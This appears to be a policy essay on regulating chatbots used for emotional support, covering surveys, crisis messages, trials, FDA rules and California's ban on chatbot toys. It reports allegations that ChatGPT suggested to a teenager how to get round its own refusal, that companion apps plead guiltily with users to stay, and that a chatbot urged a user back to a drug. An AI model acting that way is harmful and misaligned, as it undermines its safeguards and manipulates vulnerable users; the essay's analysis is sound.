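People can also learn to stop a warning without changing the behaviour that triggered it. In a 2024 Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, 14 people drove Teslas for about a month and triggered 3,858 attention warnings while using Autopilot. They usually responded within about three seconds, often by just nudging the steering wheel. Fewer warnings escalated as the weeks passed, but drivers also spent more time looking away from the road with their hands off the wheel.

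### Who turns to chatbots for company or support

Four surveys from 2025 make it hard for a chatbot company to argue that such use by young people is unforeseeable. Common Sense Media and the Pew Research Center surveyed American teenagers, and Ryan McBain and colleagues also included young adults. The Youth Endowment Fund, a British charity, surveyed teenagers in England and Wales.

| Survey | Sample | Finding |
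|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | 1,060 Americans aged 13–17, April–May 2025 | 72% had used an AI companion at least once; 52% used one regularly |
| Pew | 1,458 Americans aged 13–17, September–October 2025 | 64% used chatbots; 12% had used one for emotional support or advice |
| McBain and colleagues | 1,058 Americans aged 12–21, February–March 2025 | 13% had sought mental health advice from generative AI |
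| Youth Endowment Fund | About 11,000 people aged 13–17 in England and Wales, 2025 | 25% had used a chatbot for mental health support in the past year |

The results differ partly because the survey questions were different. The 72% includes teenagers who tried a companion once out of curiosity, so it is a poor measure of dependence. Pew's much lower figure of 12% still amounts to roughly 2.5 million American teenagers. Many young users would not regard seeking advice from a chatbot as misuse, since more than 90% of those who had done so in McBain's survey found it helpful.

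In company data, personal and emotional conversations are a small share of chatbot use but a large number of messages. OpenAI and academic economists reported in September 2025 that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. People were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, so that share was nearly 50 million. The study left out users who had said they were under 18. Anthropic had reported that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were emotional in nature, including requests for advice and companionship.

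*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that developers evaluate AI systems as if every user were a typical adult. It proposes separate tests for six stages of life, because children may misunderstand what a chatbot is and teenagers may find it harder to stop using one. Williams and Scurrell chose incidents that illustrate this argument, and several are still only allegations in lawsuits, so the paper does not establish how often companies make this mistake. It also draws attention to older people, who may be isolated and in cognitive decline, and whom surveys and safety laws often overlook.

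Some people keep using chatbots even when they want to stop. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) analysed 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and the other about chatbot addiction. The researchers used language models to help sort the posts by theme, and assigned 176 to addiction and dependency and another 153 to relapse, recovery and support. People join such forums because they are worried, so the study can't show how common the problem is, but it suggests that some heavy users already know what a warning would tell them.

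### Terms of use, age limits and crisis messages

Leachco printed its warnings on the lounger, where parents might see them, but chatbot companies put many of theirs in terms of use that few people read. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network whose terms required them to give up their first-born child. Nearly all agreed, and 98% did not mention noticing that clause or another about sharing data with intelligence agencies.

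Age limits work little better when they rely on the age users enter. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, reported in 2022 that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had an account registered with an adult's age. Chatbot companies could expect similar results. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18, which removes the hazard by design if the company can identify those users.

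Warnings within the conversation are harder to miss, but medical disclaimers have become rare. A 2025 study by Sonali Sharma and colleagues found them in about 26% of language models' answers to health questions in 2022 and about 1% by 2025. California's SB 243 now requires companion chatbots to remind known minors every three hours that they are not talking to a human and should take a break. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that reminding users a chatbot isn't human may do harm, because most already know it and a lonely person may find the reminder distressing. Their argument doesn't rest on an experiment, but legislators also had little evidence for requiring the reminders.

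The evidence for crisis messages is somewhat better. In 2019, Adam Jaroszewski and colleagues published a randomised trial run on Koko, an online peer support service. When software detected that users might be in crisis, some saw the usual referral to crisis services, while others also saw a short message that addressed common worries about contacting those services. The second group was 23% more likely to report having used a crisis service, so wording can matter. But the trial relied on users' own reports, and it did not test a chatbot that someone had been confiding in for months.

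There is very little public evidence on what users do after a chatbot shows them a crisis message. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. The company offered this as evidence of care, but it also suggests that the message was not working and that a different response was needed. A user can dismiss the message by continuing to type, much as a driver can silence an alert by touching the wheel. In the usual order of remedies, the next step would be a guard, such as ending a role-play or bringing in a trained person, though a false alarm could drive away someone who was finally talking about their problems.

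Companies could learn more by randomly assigning users in distress to different versions of a crisis message, all of which offer help, and measuring how many users open the link to a crisis service.

### Does the design encourage the misuse?

A regulator who followed Young's reasoning would want proof that a chatbot's design, and not just the user's situation, contributed to the harm. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found some evidence of this kind when they examined 1,200 farewells that users had sent to six popular companion apps. In 37% of cases, the app replied with an emotionally manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving. A company that tells users to take breaks undermines that warning if its characters plead with them to stay.

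The regulator could also compare a chatbot with safer alternatives, a comparison that was missing from the Leachco case. In the Singapore tests, some chatbots behaved much better than others with the same simulated users in crisis, so safer designs are already on the market. Comparing a companion app with a general assistant is harder, because the company could argue that people use its app for the characters' warmth. Comparing companion apps with each other would avoid that objection.

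### Users who deliberately get round safeguards

In the Raine case, OpenAI denied liability partly by alleging Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". Leachco had used almost the same list in its answer to the CPSC. OpenAI also said Adam had broken its terms by bypassing its safety measures. After Sewell Setzer's death, Character.AI said he had rewritten some of the chatbot's replies.

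These defences have a reasonable basis. No company can anticipate every trick, and a user who works hard to get a dangerous answer might have found it elsewhere with the same effort. Stricter safeguards also have disadvantages for other people. Novelists write about suicide, nurses ask about overdoses, and a person who mentions a dark mood may not want a chatbot to end the conversation. If companies were liable for every failure, they might stop their chatbots from discussing these subjects at all, which could leave some people with nobody to talk to.

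The Raine family's lawyers reply that Adam used ChatGPT as OpenAI had designed it to work. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT suggested how he could get round a refusal. If that is true, it would be very hard to call the result unforeseeable. OpenAI also acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so a user who keeps talking may weaken them without meaning to.

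Other regulators have not treated deliberate circumvention as a complete defence. Young notes that in a 1980 lawnmower case, the Fifth Circuit considered how easily users could defeat a safety guard and how likely they were to do so if it interfered with mowing. The equivalent questions for a chatbot are how much effort a bypass takes and how many people manage it. If one teenager in a million succeeds after hours of trying, that is probably abuse the company could not reasonably prevent, but the safeguard is defective if thousands succeed within a few minutes.

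An investigator could use the company's logs to find out which description is closer. They could take a random sample of harmful replies to users in crisis and sort them by whether the user had asked plainly, reached that point gradually over a long conversation, or deliberately deceived the system. The investigator should also record the user's age and condition where the logs show them, because a suicidal 14-year-old who tricks a chatbot is still one of the people the safeguard is meant to protect.

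## Controlled trials of risk and benefit

A company's logs can show how a user came to receive a harmful reply, but not how that user would have fared without the chatbot. A randomised controlled trial can show this for a group of people. Researchers randomly assign people to the product or an alternative, so the groups start out alike, and then compare what happens to them.

The closest precedent for using trials to judge chatbots is the FDA's warning on antidepressants for young people. It concerned suicidal thoughts in a vulnerable group, and the agency based it mainly on trials.

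### The antidepressant warning

The concern that fluoxetine could make patients suicidal began with case reports. *Depression, suicidality and antidepressants* recounts that in 1990 Martin Teicher and colleagues at Harvard described six depressed patients who, in their view, had become suicidal because of the drug. Six cases could not settle whether the drug was responsible, because depression itself can make people suicidal.

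By 2003 manufacturers had tested the newer antidepressants on several thousand children and teenagers, but their records of suicidal events were unreliable. One company had filed suicidal behaviour under "emotional lability". Another record listed a girl slapping her own face as a suicide attempt. The FDA therefore asked specialists at Columbia University to reread the descriptions of more than 400 events and sort them into categories such as attempts, suicidal thoughts and accidents. The specialists did not know who had taken the drug, so their expectations could not bias the sorting.

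The agency then pooled 24 short trials with about 4,400 patients. According to *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants*, about 4% of those on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on a placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* gives the relative risk as 1.95, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.28 to 2.98. Chance was therefore an unlikely explanation, but the drugs could have raised the risk by as little as about a quarter or as much as tripled it.

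No single trial could have shown this. The average trial had about 180 patients, so it would have produced roughly two events in the placebo group and four in the drug group.

In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on antidepressants about suicidal thinking and behaviour in patients under 18. It extended the warning to adults under 25 in 2007. No patient had died in the trials behind the 2004 warning, and there was little evidence on the patients at greatest risk because the trials had typically excluded anyone who was already suicidal.

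Later analyses have mostly found an increase, but their estimates of its size differ. *Effects of somatic treatments on suicidal ideation and completed suicides* cites several that put it at 58% to 70%, and another, by Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues, that found a difference of only 0.7 percentage points. *Risk of Suicidal Behaviors and Antidepressant Exposure Among Children and Adolescents* notes that some recent analyses found no significant increase except with the drug venlafaxine.

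### What happened after the warning

Doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants to young Americans after the warning. Researchers still dispute whether that cost lives.

In 2007 Robert Gibbons and colleagues linked a 22% fall in antidepressant prescriptions to a 14% rise in youth suicides between 2003 and 2004. The timing fits poorly with the boxed warning as the cause, because the FDA didn't issue it until October 2004, although it had issued milder advisories earlier.

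Christine Lu and colleagues made a stronger case in 2014, using records from 11 American health plans to compare what happened after the warning with what earlier trends would have predicted. By the second year, antidepressant use among adolescents was about 31% lower than expected. There was no detectable change in suicides. The researchers estimated suicide attempts by counting one type of injury that often results from them, which was about 22% more common than expected. Critics replied that many such injuries are accidents, that most attempts are recorded under other codes, and that other national data showed no rise in attempts.

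The warning also affected people it did not cover. *Impact of class-level labelling change on prescriptions of antidepressants for adolescents*, a Japanese study, notes that earlier research found effects on prescribing outside the target group. In Lu's data, antidepressant use by older adults also fell.

*The FDA “Black Box” Warning on Antidepressant Suicide Risk in Young Adults* questions the warning's validity and describes two depressed patients whose refusal of medication may have raised their risk of suicidal behaviour. In *Duty to Warn*, Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020) argue that the evidence justifies the warning. They say, for example, that a study which found no added risk from fluoxetine probably used an invalid measure of suicidal thinking. But in 2024 Stephen Soumerai and colleagues reviewed the before-and-after studies with stronger designs and concluded that the warnings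 had reduced care for depression and were followed by more suicidal behaviour and deaths.

The fall in treatment is much better established than any effect on suicide. Even so, the FDA had trials of the drugs but no trials of the warning's effects. It hoped the warning would lead doctors to watch new patients more closely, but Soumerai and colleagues found little sign that they did.

Restrictions on chatbots could also do harm, for instance by leaving some users with nobody to talk to. In February 2023, after the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, some users were so upset that the moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention services. A regulator could measure such effects by requiring companies to introduce a new restriction in stages, starting with randomly chosen accounts. Comparing users who had the restriction with those who did not yet have it would show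 whether it helped or did harm.

### Trials of general-purpose and companion chatbots

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that randomly assigned 981 adults to nine groups and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each group used text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and talked about personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked. According to the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the team recruited participants through an online research service and paid them $100 each for finishing.

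Participants became very slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less with other people. Because every group used ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes.

The differences between the groups were also small. For the same amount of use, users of the voice versions scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower than text users on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, about a twentieth of the typical spread among participants at the start. They also scored 0.07 to 0.11 points lower on an emotional dependence scale from 1 to 5. People assigned personal subjects ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but 0.06 points less dependent.

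Adjusting for time weakens even these comparisons. Voice users talked for 5.6 to 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text users. Comparing people with equal use therefore means comparing an average voice user with an unusually keen text user, and random assignment no longer guarantees that they are alike.

Heavier users ended the study lonelier and more dependent, and they socialised less. But participants chose how long to talk, so this result has the same weakness as the surveys that link depression to AI use. Nobody in the trial used ChatGPT as heavily as the people in the lawsuits. The average participant spent about two and a half hours on it over four weeks, while Allan Brooks spent about 300 hours over three weeks.

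A smaller trial included people who did not use the chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. The researchers found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships at this dose, but chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks.

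### Trials of chatbots built for therapy

In 2025, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College reported much larger effects from Therabot, a chatbot they had designed to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy. They recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. Half used Therabot for four weeks while the rest were on a waiting list.

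After four weeks, depression had improved in the Therabot group by about 0.85 standard deviations more than in the waiting group. If improvement followed a bell curve, the average Therabot user would have improved more than about 80% of the people waiting. The effects on anxiety and eating disorder symptoms were somewhat smaller.

Jacobson told an FDA committee that his team had monitored all messages in the Therabot trial in near real time and intervened when necessary, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Staff contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns and corrected 13 inappropriate replies. A company that released the same program without those staff could not assume it would be as safe.

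A waiting list is also a weak comparison, because people who know they are getting help tend to report feeling better. A study with no comparison group is weaker still. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 adults who used a chatbot trained for mental health. Their depression scores improved by an average of 0.93 standard deviations in ten weeks, which looks at least as good as Therabot's result. But people often sign up for help when they feel worst, so many would have improved anyway. Even with that average improvement, the researchers classed 57% of participants as not responding.

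Regulators can learn more from the trials of 2026 about how well chatbots conduct therapy than about whether patients recover. In March, Max Rollwage and colleagues at the company Limbic published a study of 227 people with problems such as low mood or worry, none of whom reported being at risk of harming themselves. Each had one session with a human therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same model inside Limbic's safety and therapy software. According to Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), 22 clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing who had conducted each session. Limbic's version averaged 4.5 on a standard scale of therapeutic skill, compared with 3.2 for the model alone, and also scored higher than the human therapists. The study did not measure whether anyone's symptoms improved.

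In *GenAI-DBT*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) assigned 45 university students to a chatbot that taught emotional skills, a general-purpose chatbot or a web page. The wording of students' messages became more positive by 4.28 points with the specialised chatbot and by 1.59 points with the general one. The researchers say their findings do not establish clinical benefit. The trial is also too small to reveal an uncommon harm, and positive wording is a poor measure of health.

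### Why trials cannot count suicides

Researchers usually make a trial large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates of an event in the two groups, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The rarer the event, the larger the trial has to be. Suppose a product doubles the risk of each of these outcomes:

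| Outcome | Rate without the product | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or behaviour in a short antidepressant trial | 2% | 1,140 |
| Hospital-treated self-harm over a year | 0.2% | 11,700 |
| Suicide over a year | 0.014% | 168,000 |
| Suicide over four weeks | 0.0011% | 2.2 million |

To detect a 10% increase in suicides over a year, a trial would need almost 12 million people in each group. Among the 981 participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial, there was only about a 1% chance of even one suicide in four weeks at the usual population rate. These figures assume that nobody drops out.

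Pooling drug trials adds patients, but each is followed only briefly. Khan, Fahl Mar and colleagues (2018), in *Decreased suicide rates in recent antidepressant clinical trials*, combined 14 drug programmes with 40,857 patients, who spent a total of about 10,890 years in the trials, or roughly three months each. At a suicide rate of 14 per 100,000 a year, one or two deaths would be expected in that time. Depressed patients have a higher rate, but *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk* notes that trials usually exclude acutely suicidal people, who are the most likely to die.

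The largest AI companies have enough users for a trial of this size. They would still need to find out which participants had died, and no ethics committee should let them assign suicidal people to a chatbot known to give dangerous replies.

### How well substitute outcomes predict severe harm

Since trials can't count deaths, researchers measure something more common, such as suicidal thoughts, loneliness or dependence. Such a measure is useful only if a product that changes it also changes the number of deaths in the same direction.

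Measuring a substitute for the outcome can mislead even when the substitute is a known sign of danger. After a heart attack, patients with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppressed those beats. Researchers later compared two of the drugs with a placebo in a large trial and found that the drugs increased deaths even though they suppressed the irregular beats. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

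Suicidal thoughts are more closely linked to suicide than loneliness is, but they still predict it poorly. In 2022 about 13 million American adults seriously considered suicide, 1.6 million attempted it, and about 49,000 Americans died by it. A 2017 review of 365 studies by Joseph Franklin and colleagues found that risk factors, including earlier suicidal thoughts, predicted later suicidal behaviour only slightly better than chance. A product that doubles suicidal thoughts is worrying, but it may not double deaths.

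Fang and colleagues cite research linking chronic loneliness to a nearly 30% higher risk of death. That research compared lonely people with others over long periods, so it does not show that a difference of a few hundredths of a point on a loneliness scale matters. The link between emotional dependence and severe harm is even less certain, because people can rely heavily on a chatbot without being suicidal, and someone who is suicidal can get a dangerous reply in a first conversation.

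Averages can also hide severe harm to a few people. If a chatbot made 999 users slightly less lonely and seriously harmed the thousandth, the average would show a benefit. Trials should therefore report how many participants got much worse, along with every crisis the chatbot missed.

### Weighing the benefits

Under product safety law, a benefit lost because of a rule counts as part of the rule's burden. The FDA more directly compares a drug's or device's probable benefits with its risks for the people meant to use it.

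The analysis of youth antidepressant trials by Bridge and colleagues shows how this works. They estimated that doctors had to treat 8 young people for one more to improve, and 143 for one more to have suicidal thoughts or make an attempt. For every 1,000 treated:

1,000 ÷ 8 = 125 more improve
1,000 ÷ 143 ≈ 7 more become suicidal

The numbers alone cannot determine what regulators should do, because improvement and suicidal thinking are not equally important. How much risk of suicidal thinking to accept for a given chance of improvement is a value judgment, according to *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants*. The FDA's warning let doctors make that judgment for each patient, which a ban would have prevented.

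Nobody can yet do this calculation for chatbots. The Therabot trial suggests that barring vulnerable users from chatbots would deprive some people with depression or anxiety of help. Caroline Pearson, whose institute evaluates digital health products, told the FDA committee that such tools help most when people are receiving no other care.

There is less evidence that companion chatbots help. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in short experiments that talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, but the three-week trial showed no lasting improvement. In a 2024 survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, 30 of 1,006 student Replika users said the app had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Those accounts deserve attention, but the students had chosen to use the app and the survey had no comparison group.

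The trials therefore give a regulator little reason to bar everyone with a mental health problem from using chatbots. The evidence of benefit is strongest for people with milder depression or anxiety. The trials don't show whether a ban would help or harm suicidal people, because the therapy trials excluded them. They also don't show how a ban would affect children.

### Chatbots as medical devices

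The FDA treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent an illness. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) explains that the agency can infer this intention from the maker's claims, the software's design or the way it reaches users. The agency chooses not to regulate some low-risk devices, such as an app that offers psychiatric patients a coping skill when they feel anxious.

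In November 2025 the agency asked its advisory committee about a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to depressed adults who were not in therapy. Members thought the chatbot could widen access to care, but they worried about missed crises, unsafe advice and overuse. They wanted trials that compared it with something stronger than a waiting list, excluded fewer people, and counted the emergencies it failed to recognise. They considered versions sold without a prescription much riskier. For patients aged 21 or under, they wanted large trials in that age group and continuous oversight by clinicians.

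The FDA had already described a better comparison. Because many psychiatric patients improve on a placebo, it wants the control group to use something that matches the device in everything except the treatment. For a therapy chatbot, that might be an equally friendly program that uses no therapeutic techniques.

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised 1,614 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI to treat a mental health condition (Moen, 2026, *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*). Two companies have nevertheless entered a pilot scheme, TEMPO, which lets manufacturers offer devices to some Medicare patients and collect data before the FDA has authorised them. MedTech Dive reports that Limbic will use an AI voice agent, overseen by a clinician, to provide therapy by telephone, and that SonderMind will offer an app alongside therapy or medication. SonderMind's app is for adults aged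 22 and over (Becker's Behavioral Health, *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*). Both companies exclude suicidal patients.

The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) says the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices in the pilot are effective. Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, nevertheless infers from Limbic's selection for the pilot that the FDA found Limbic's clinical evidence sufficient for the market. If the companies in the pilot report only how their own patients improve, the results will have the same weakness as the study by Hull and colleagues.

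In August 2026 the FDA also published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives 19 October as the deadline for comments, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500, with conflicting advice. According to Innolitics, the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That could suit software that changes often, but only if the monitoring can detect the harms that small trials miss. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* makes clear that the paper is not guidance.

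General-purpose and companion chatbots mostly fall outside this work, even though many people use them for support. This boundary is hard to defend in practice. Thomas Hull, whose study recruited people with at least moderate depression or anxiety, told the FDA committee that generative AI wellness products, including his company's app, can remain low risk under existing guidance. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, objected that wellness and treatment overlap, and that a user with mild problems can quickly reach a crisis. By her reasoning, the FDA should consider who uses an app as well as what its maker claims. To regulate a companion app that makes no medical claims, the FDA would have to prove from the app's design or distribution that the company intended it as treatment.

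## Bans made before the harm is proven

A good trial of chatbots and children could take years, and legislators may not want to wait. They can instead impose a precautionary ban, a ban or pause that takes effect while the evidence of harm is still uncertain. European law allows such bans, subject to conditions. American product safety law gives the Consumer Product Safety Commission much less freedom to impose them, and the Fifth Circuit threw out the commission's ban on foam insulation largely because the commission could not show how big the risk was. In the United States, a precautionary ban therefore usually has to come from a legislature, as California's ban on chatbot toys did.

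### What precaution requires in European law

Under the European Commission's communication of February 2000, authorities may invoke the precautionary principle once they have identified a possible danger and scientists have evaluated the evidence but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. They may not invoke it without a scientific reason to suspect the danger.

A dispute about animal feed raised the question of how an uncertain risk differs from a hypothetical one. Farmers were giving healthy animals low doses of antibiotics to make them grow faster. Many scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to bacteria that infect people. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union banned four of these antibiotics from feed, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made.

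The evidence against virginiamycin was incomplete. Denmark had reported that resistance could spread from animals to people, but Danish doctors were not yet treating patients with that class of antibiotic (Segnana 2002, *The Precautionary Principle*). The EU's own scientific committee saw no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. It thought a full risk assessment was impossible until someone had measured how much resistance passed from livestock to people. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats, which the committee said contained nothing new.

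Pfizer sued, and the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban in September 2002. The judges held that a preventive measure cannot be based on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". The Council needed as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed, with enough evidence to indicate a risk, but it did not have to prove that the risk was real or how serious the effects would be. A risk must involve some probability of harm, and an authority may not insist on "zero risk", according to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

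The Council was also free to disagree with its scientific committee if it gave reasons of at least the same scientific quality. Segnana defends this because scientists can describe an uncertain risk, but whether society should accept it is a political question. The judges gave weight to the fact that antibiotic resistance is almost irreversible. If the Council had waited for patients to fall ill, a ban would have come too late to help.

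In a companion case, the drug company Alpharma objected that the committee had given no opinion on its product, bacitracin zinc. The court let the Council rely on what scientists knew about related antibiotics. A regulator could try similar reasoning to apply evidence about chatbot apps to chatbot toys, but would have to explain why the two are alike in the ways that matter.

The Commission's communication also sets conditions for any precautionary measure. The measure has to be consistent with how authorities treat similar products, and it has to be proportionate, so a total ban is appropriate only if a milder measure would not give enough protection. Authorities should compare the benefits and drawbacks of acting with those of doing nothing. They should also review the measure as the science progresses, rather than on a fixed date.

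Someone also has to produce the missing evidence. If a product needs approval before sale, as drugs and pesticides do, the company must supply it. For ordinary goods, the authority usually has to show that a product is dangerous, although the Commission thought legislators could shift this burden to the maker in particular cases.

The Council had called its antibiotics ban an interim measure that it could reconsider after further investigation. The EU never allowed the four drugs as growth promoters again, and it ended the use of the remaining antibiotics for that purpose in 2006.

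### Emergency and interim bans

In December 1999 the European Commission used its emergency powers to ban six phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic, from toys meant for children under three to put in their mouths. High doses of some phthalates had damaged the livers, kidneys or testicles of rodents, and a baby who chews a soft plastic ring swallows a little of the softener. Nobody had identified a child made ill this way.

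The emergency ban could last only three months at a time, and the Commission kept renewing it until a permanent law, passed in 2005, replaced it in January 2007. Short renewals are supposed to make officials look at the evidence again, but they can easily become routine. By 2003, an EU risk assessment had found that one of the six chemicals, DINP, was unlikely to harm children through toys. As a precaution, the permanent law still banned DINP in toys that children could put in their mouths. Ten years after that assessment, the EU's chemicals agency reviewed the evidence and concluded that it could not rule out a risk if the restriction ended.

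Australia puts a firmer limit on interim bans, which can last no more than 120 days. A minister can ban a consumer product for 60 days if it appears that the product may injure someone, including through foreseeable misuse, and can extend the ban twice, by up to 30 days each time. In March 2017 the national government used this power to ban decorative alcohol burners, which had badly burned people refilling them. A mandatory safety standard replaced the ban in July, as it reached its limit.

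The deadline gave officials a strong reason to finish the standard. Australian consumer law counts computer software as goods, so a minister could probably use the same power against a chatbot, but four months would be very little time to write a safety standard for one.

### The ban on electric shock devices

The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center, a residential school in Massachusetts, gives electric shocks to some residents with intellectual and developmental disabilities to stop them from hurting themselves or attacking others. These residents wear electrodes on their skin, and staff trigger the shocks by remote control. About 50 people, all at this school, were subject to the shocks when the FDA acted.

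The FDA proposed to ban the devices for this purpose in April 2016 and issued the final rule in March 2020. It found that they caused pain, burns and psychological harm, including depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. Its evidence was case reports, small studies, expert opinion, accounts from former residents and the school's own records, with no controlled trial. The FDA reasoned that the published reports probably understated the harm, because many of the residents had difficulty communicating what the shocks did to them.

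The evidence of benefit was also weak. Shocks could interrupt dangerous behaviour immediately, but the FDA found little good evidence that the improvement lasted. It also concluded that other behavioural treatments worked for most patients at much lower risk. The school and some parents replied that those treatments had already failed their children, whose self-injury could be life-threatening.

In July 2021 the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule by two votes to one, with Chief Judge Srinivasan dissenting. The majority did not reject any of this evidence. The FDA had left similar devices on the market for other uses, such as helping people stop smoking. The majority held that the agency could ban a device altogether but not for just one use, because the same statute forbids the FDA to interfere with doctors' use of legally marketed devices.

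Congress changed the statute in December 2022 so that the FDA can ban a device for particular uses. The agency proposed the ban again in March 2024 but had not made it final by the end of 2025, almost ten years after its first proposal. In 2023, the highest court in Massachusetts left in place an old settlement that protects the school's treatments from state regulators.

The case is relevant to chatbots because the FDA treated psychological harm as an injury and relied on indirect evidence about people who could not report it themselves. Small children with talking toys are in a similar position. When a therapy chatbot is legally a medical device, the 2022 amendment would also let the FDA ban it for suicidal teenagers, if the evidence supported that, and leave it available to adults with mild depression.

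### California's pause on chatbot toys

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 867 on 10 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), the law bans making or selling toys that include a companion chatbot. It defines a toy as a physical product "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for play by children under 16. The ban starts on 1 January 2027 and ends automatically on 1 January 2031. Families may keep toys they already own. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

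Legislators had case reports and laboratory tests, but no injury data on toys. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026) describes the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, and a Texas lawsuit alleging that a Character.AI chatbot encouraged a 17-year-old with autism to harm himself. It also quotes an experiment in which a chatbot told a fictional taxi driver to go back to a drug he was trying to quit. For toys, it relies on the PIRG tests. The harmed users in these cases were all teenagers using apps, and the analysis cites no child hurt by a toy.

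The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026) uses much of the same evidence. It also quotes a 2024 report in which OpenAI noticed early testers using language that expressed attachment and called for more research on how such bonds develop over time. The committee acknowledges that chatbots at their best can improve social skills, support learning and ease loneliness.

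Supporters described the bill as precautionary. Its sponsor, the advocacy group Children Now (2026), argued that a single flaw could affect millions of children at once, and that an update could change a toy's behaviour after parents had bought it. Both points are right, though an update can also repair every toy at once. The makers of lawn darts had no way to do that.

The inference from apps to toys has some support, since the talking bear Kumma ran on GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT also used. But a six-year-old asking a bear for a story is in a very different situation from a suicidal 16-year-old. The teenagers' deaths are evidence that this technology can be dangerous to a young person in crisis, but weak evidence of how often a toy would harm a small child.

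The age limit changed twice while the bill was before the legislature:

| Date | Which toys the bill covered |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 (first draft) | Products designed or intended for children aged 12 or under |
| 23 February 2026 | Products designed or intended for children under 18 |
| 13 August 2026 | Physical products designed, marketed or manufactured for children under 18 |
| 27 August 2026 | The same, for children under 16 |

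The first age limit comes from the California Senate's draft (2025), and the last from its *Senate Supplemental File #2* (2026). Legislators had no figures on toy injuries at any age, so they could not have used data to choose between 12, 16 and 18. The first draft probably fitted the evidence best, because makers advertise these toys to children as young as three, while a 15-year-old who wants to talk to a chatbot will use an app.

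The bill had few opponents. The Civil Justice Association of California, which campaigns against what it considers excessive litigation, argued that the bill's vague definition of a toy could cover products that are not mainly toys and would lead to lawsuits. The California Retailers Association wanted shops to be liable only if they knew a product broke the law, but the final text contains no such condition.

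In *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, makes the more fundamental objection that manufacturers gain nothing by competing on safety, because the ban applies equally to toys with content filters and parental controls and to toys with no safeguards. The foundation also warned that the under-18 limit could cover tutoring tools. The August amendments partly addressed this by limiting the ban to physical products for under-16s.

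None of this had much effect on the votes. The bill passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate unanimously, according to *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla.

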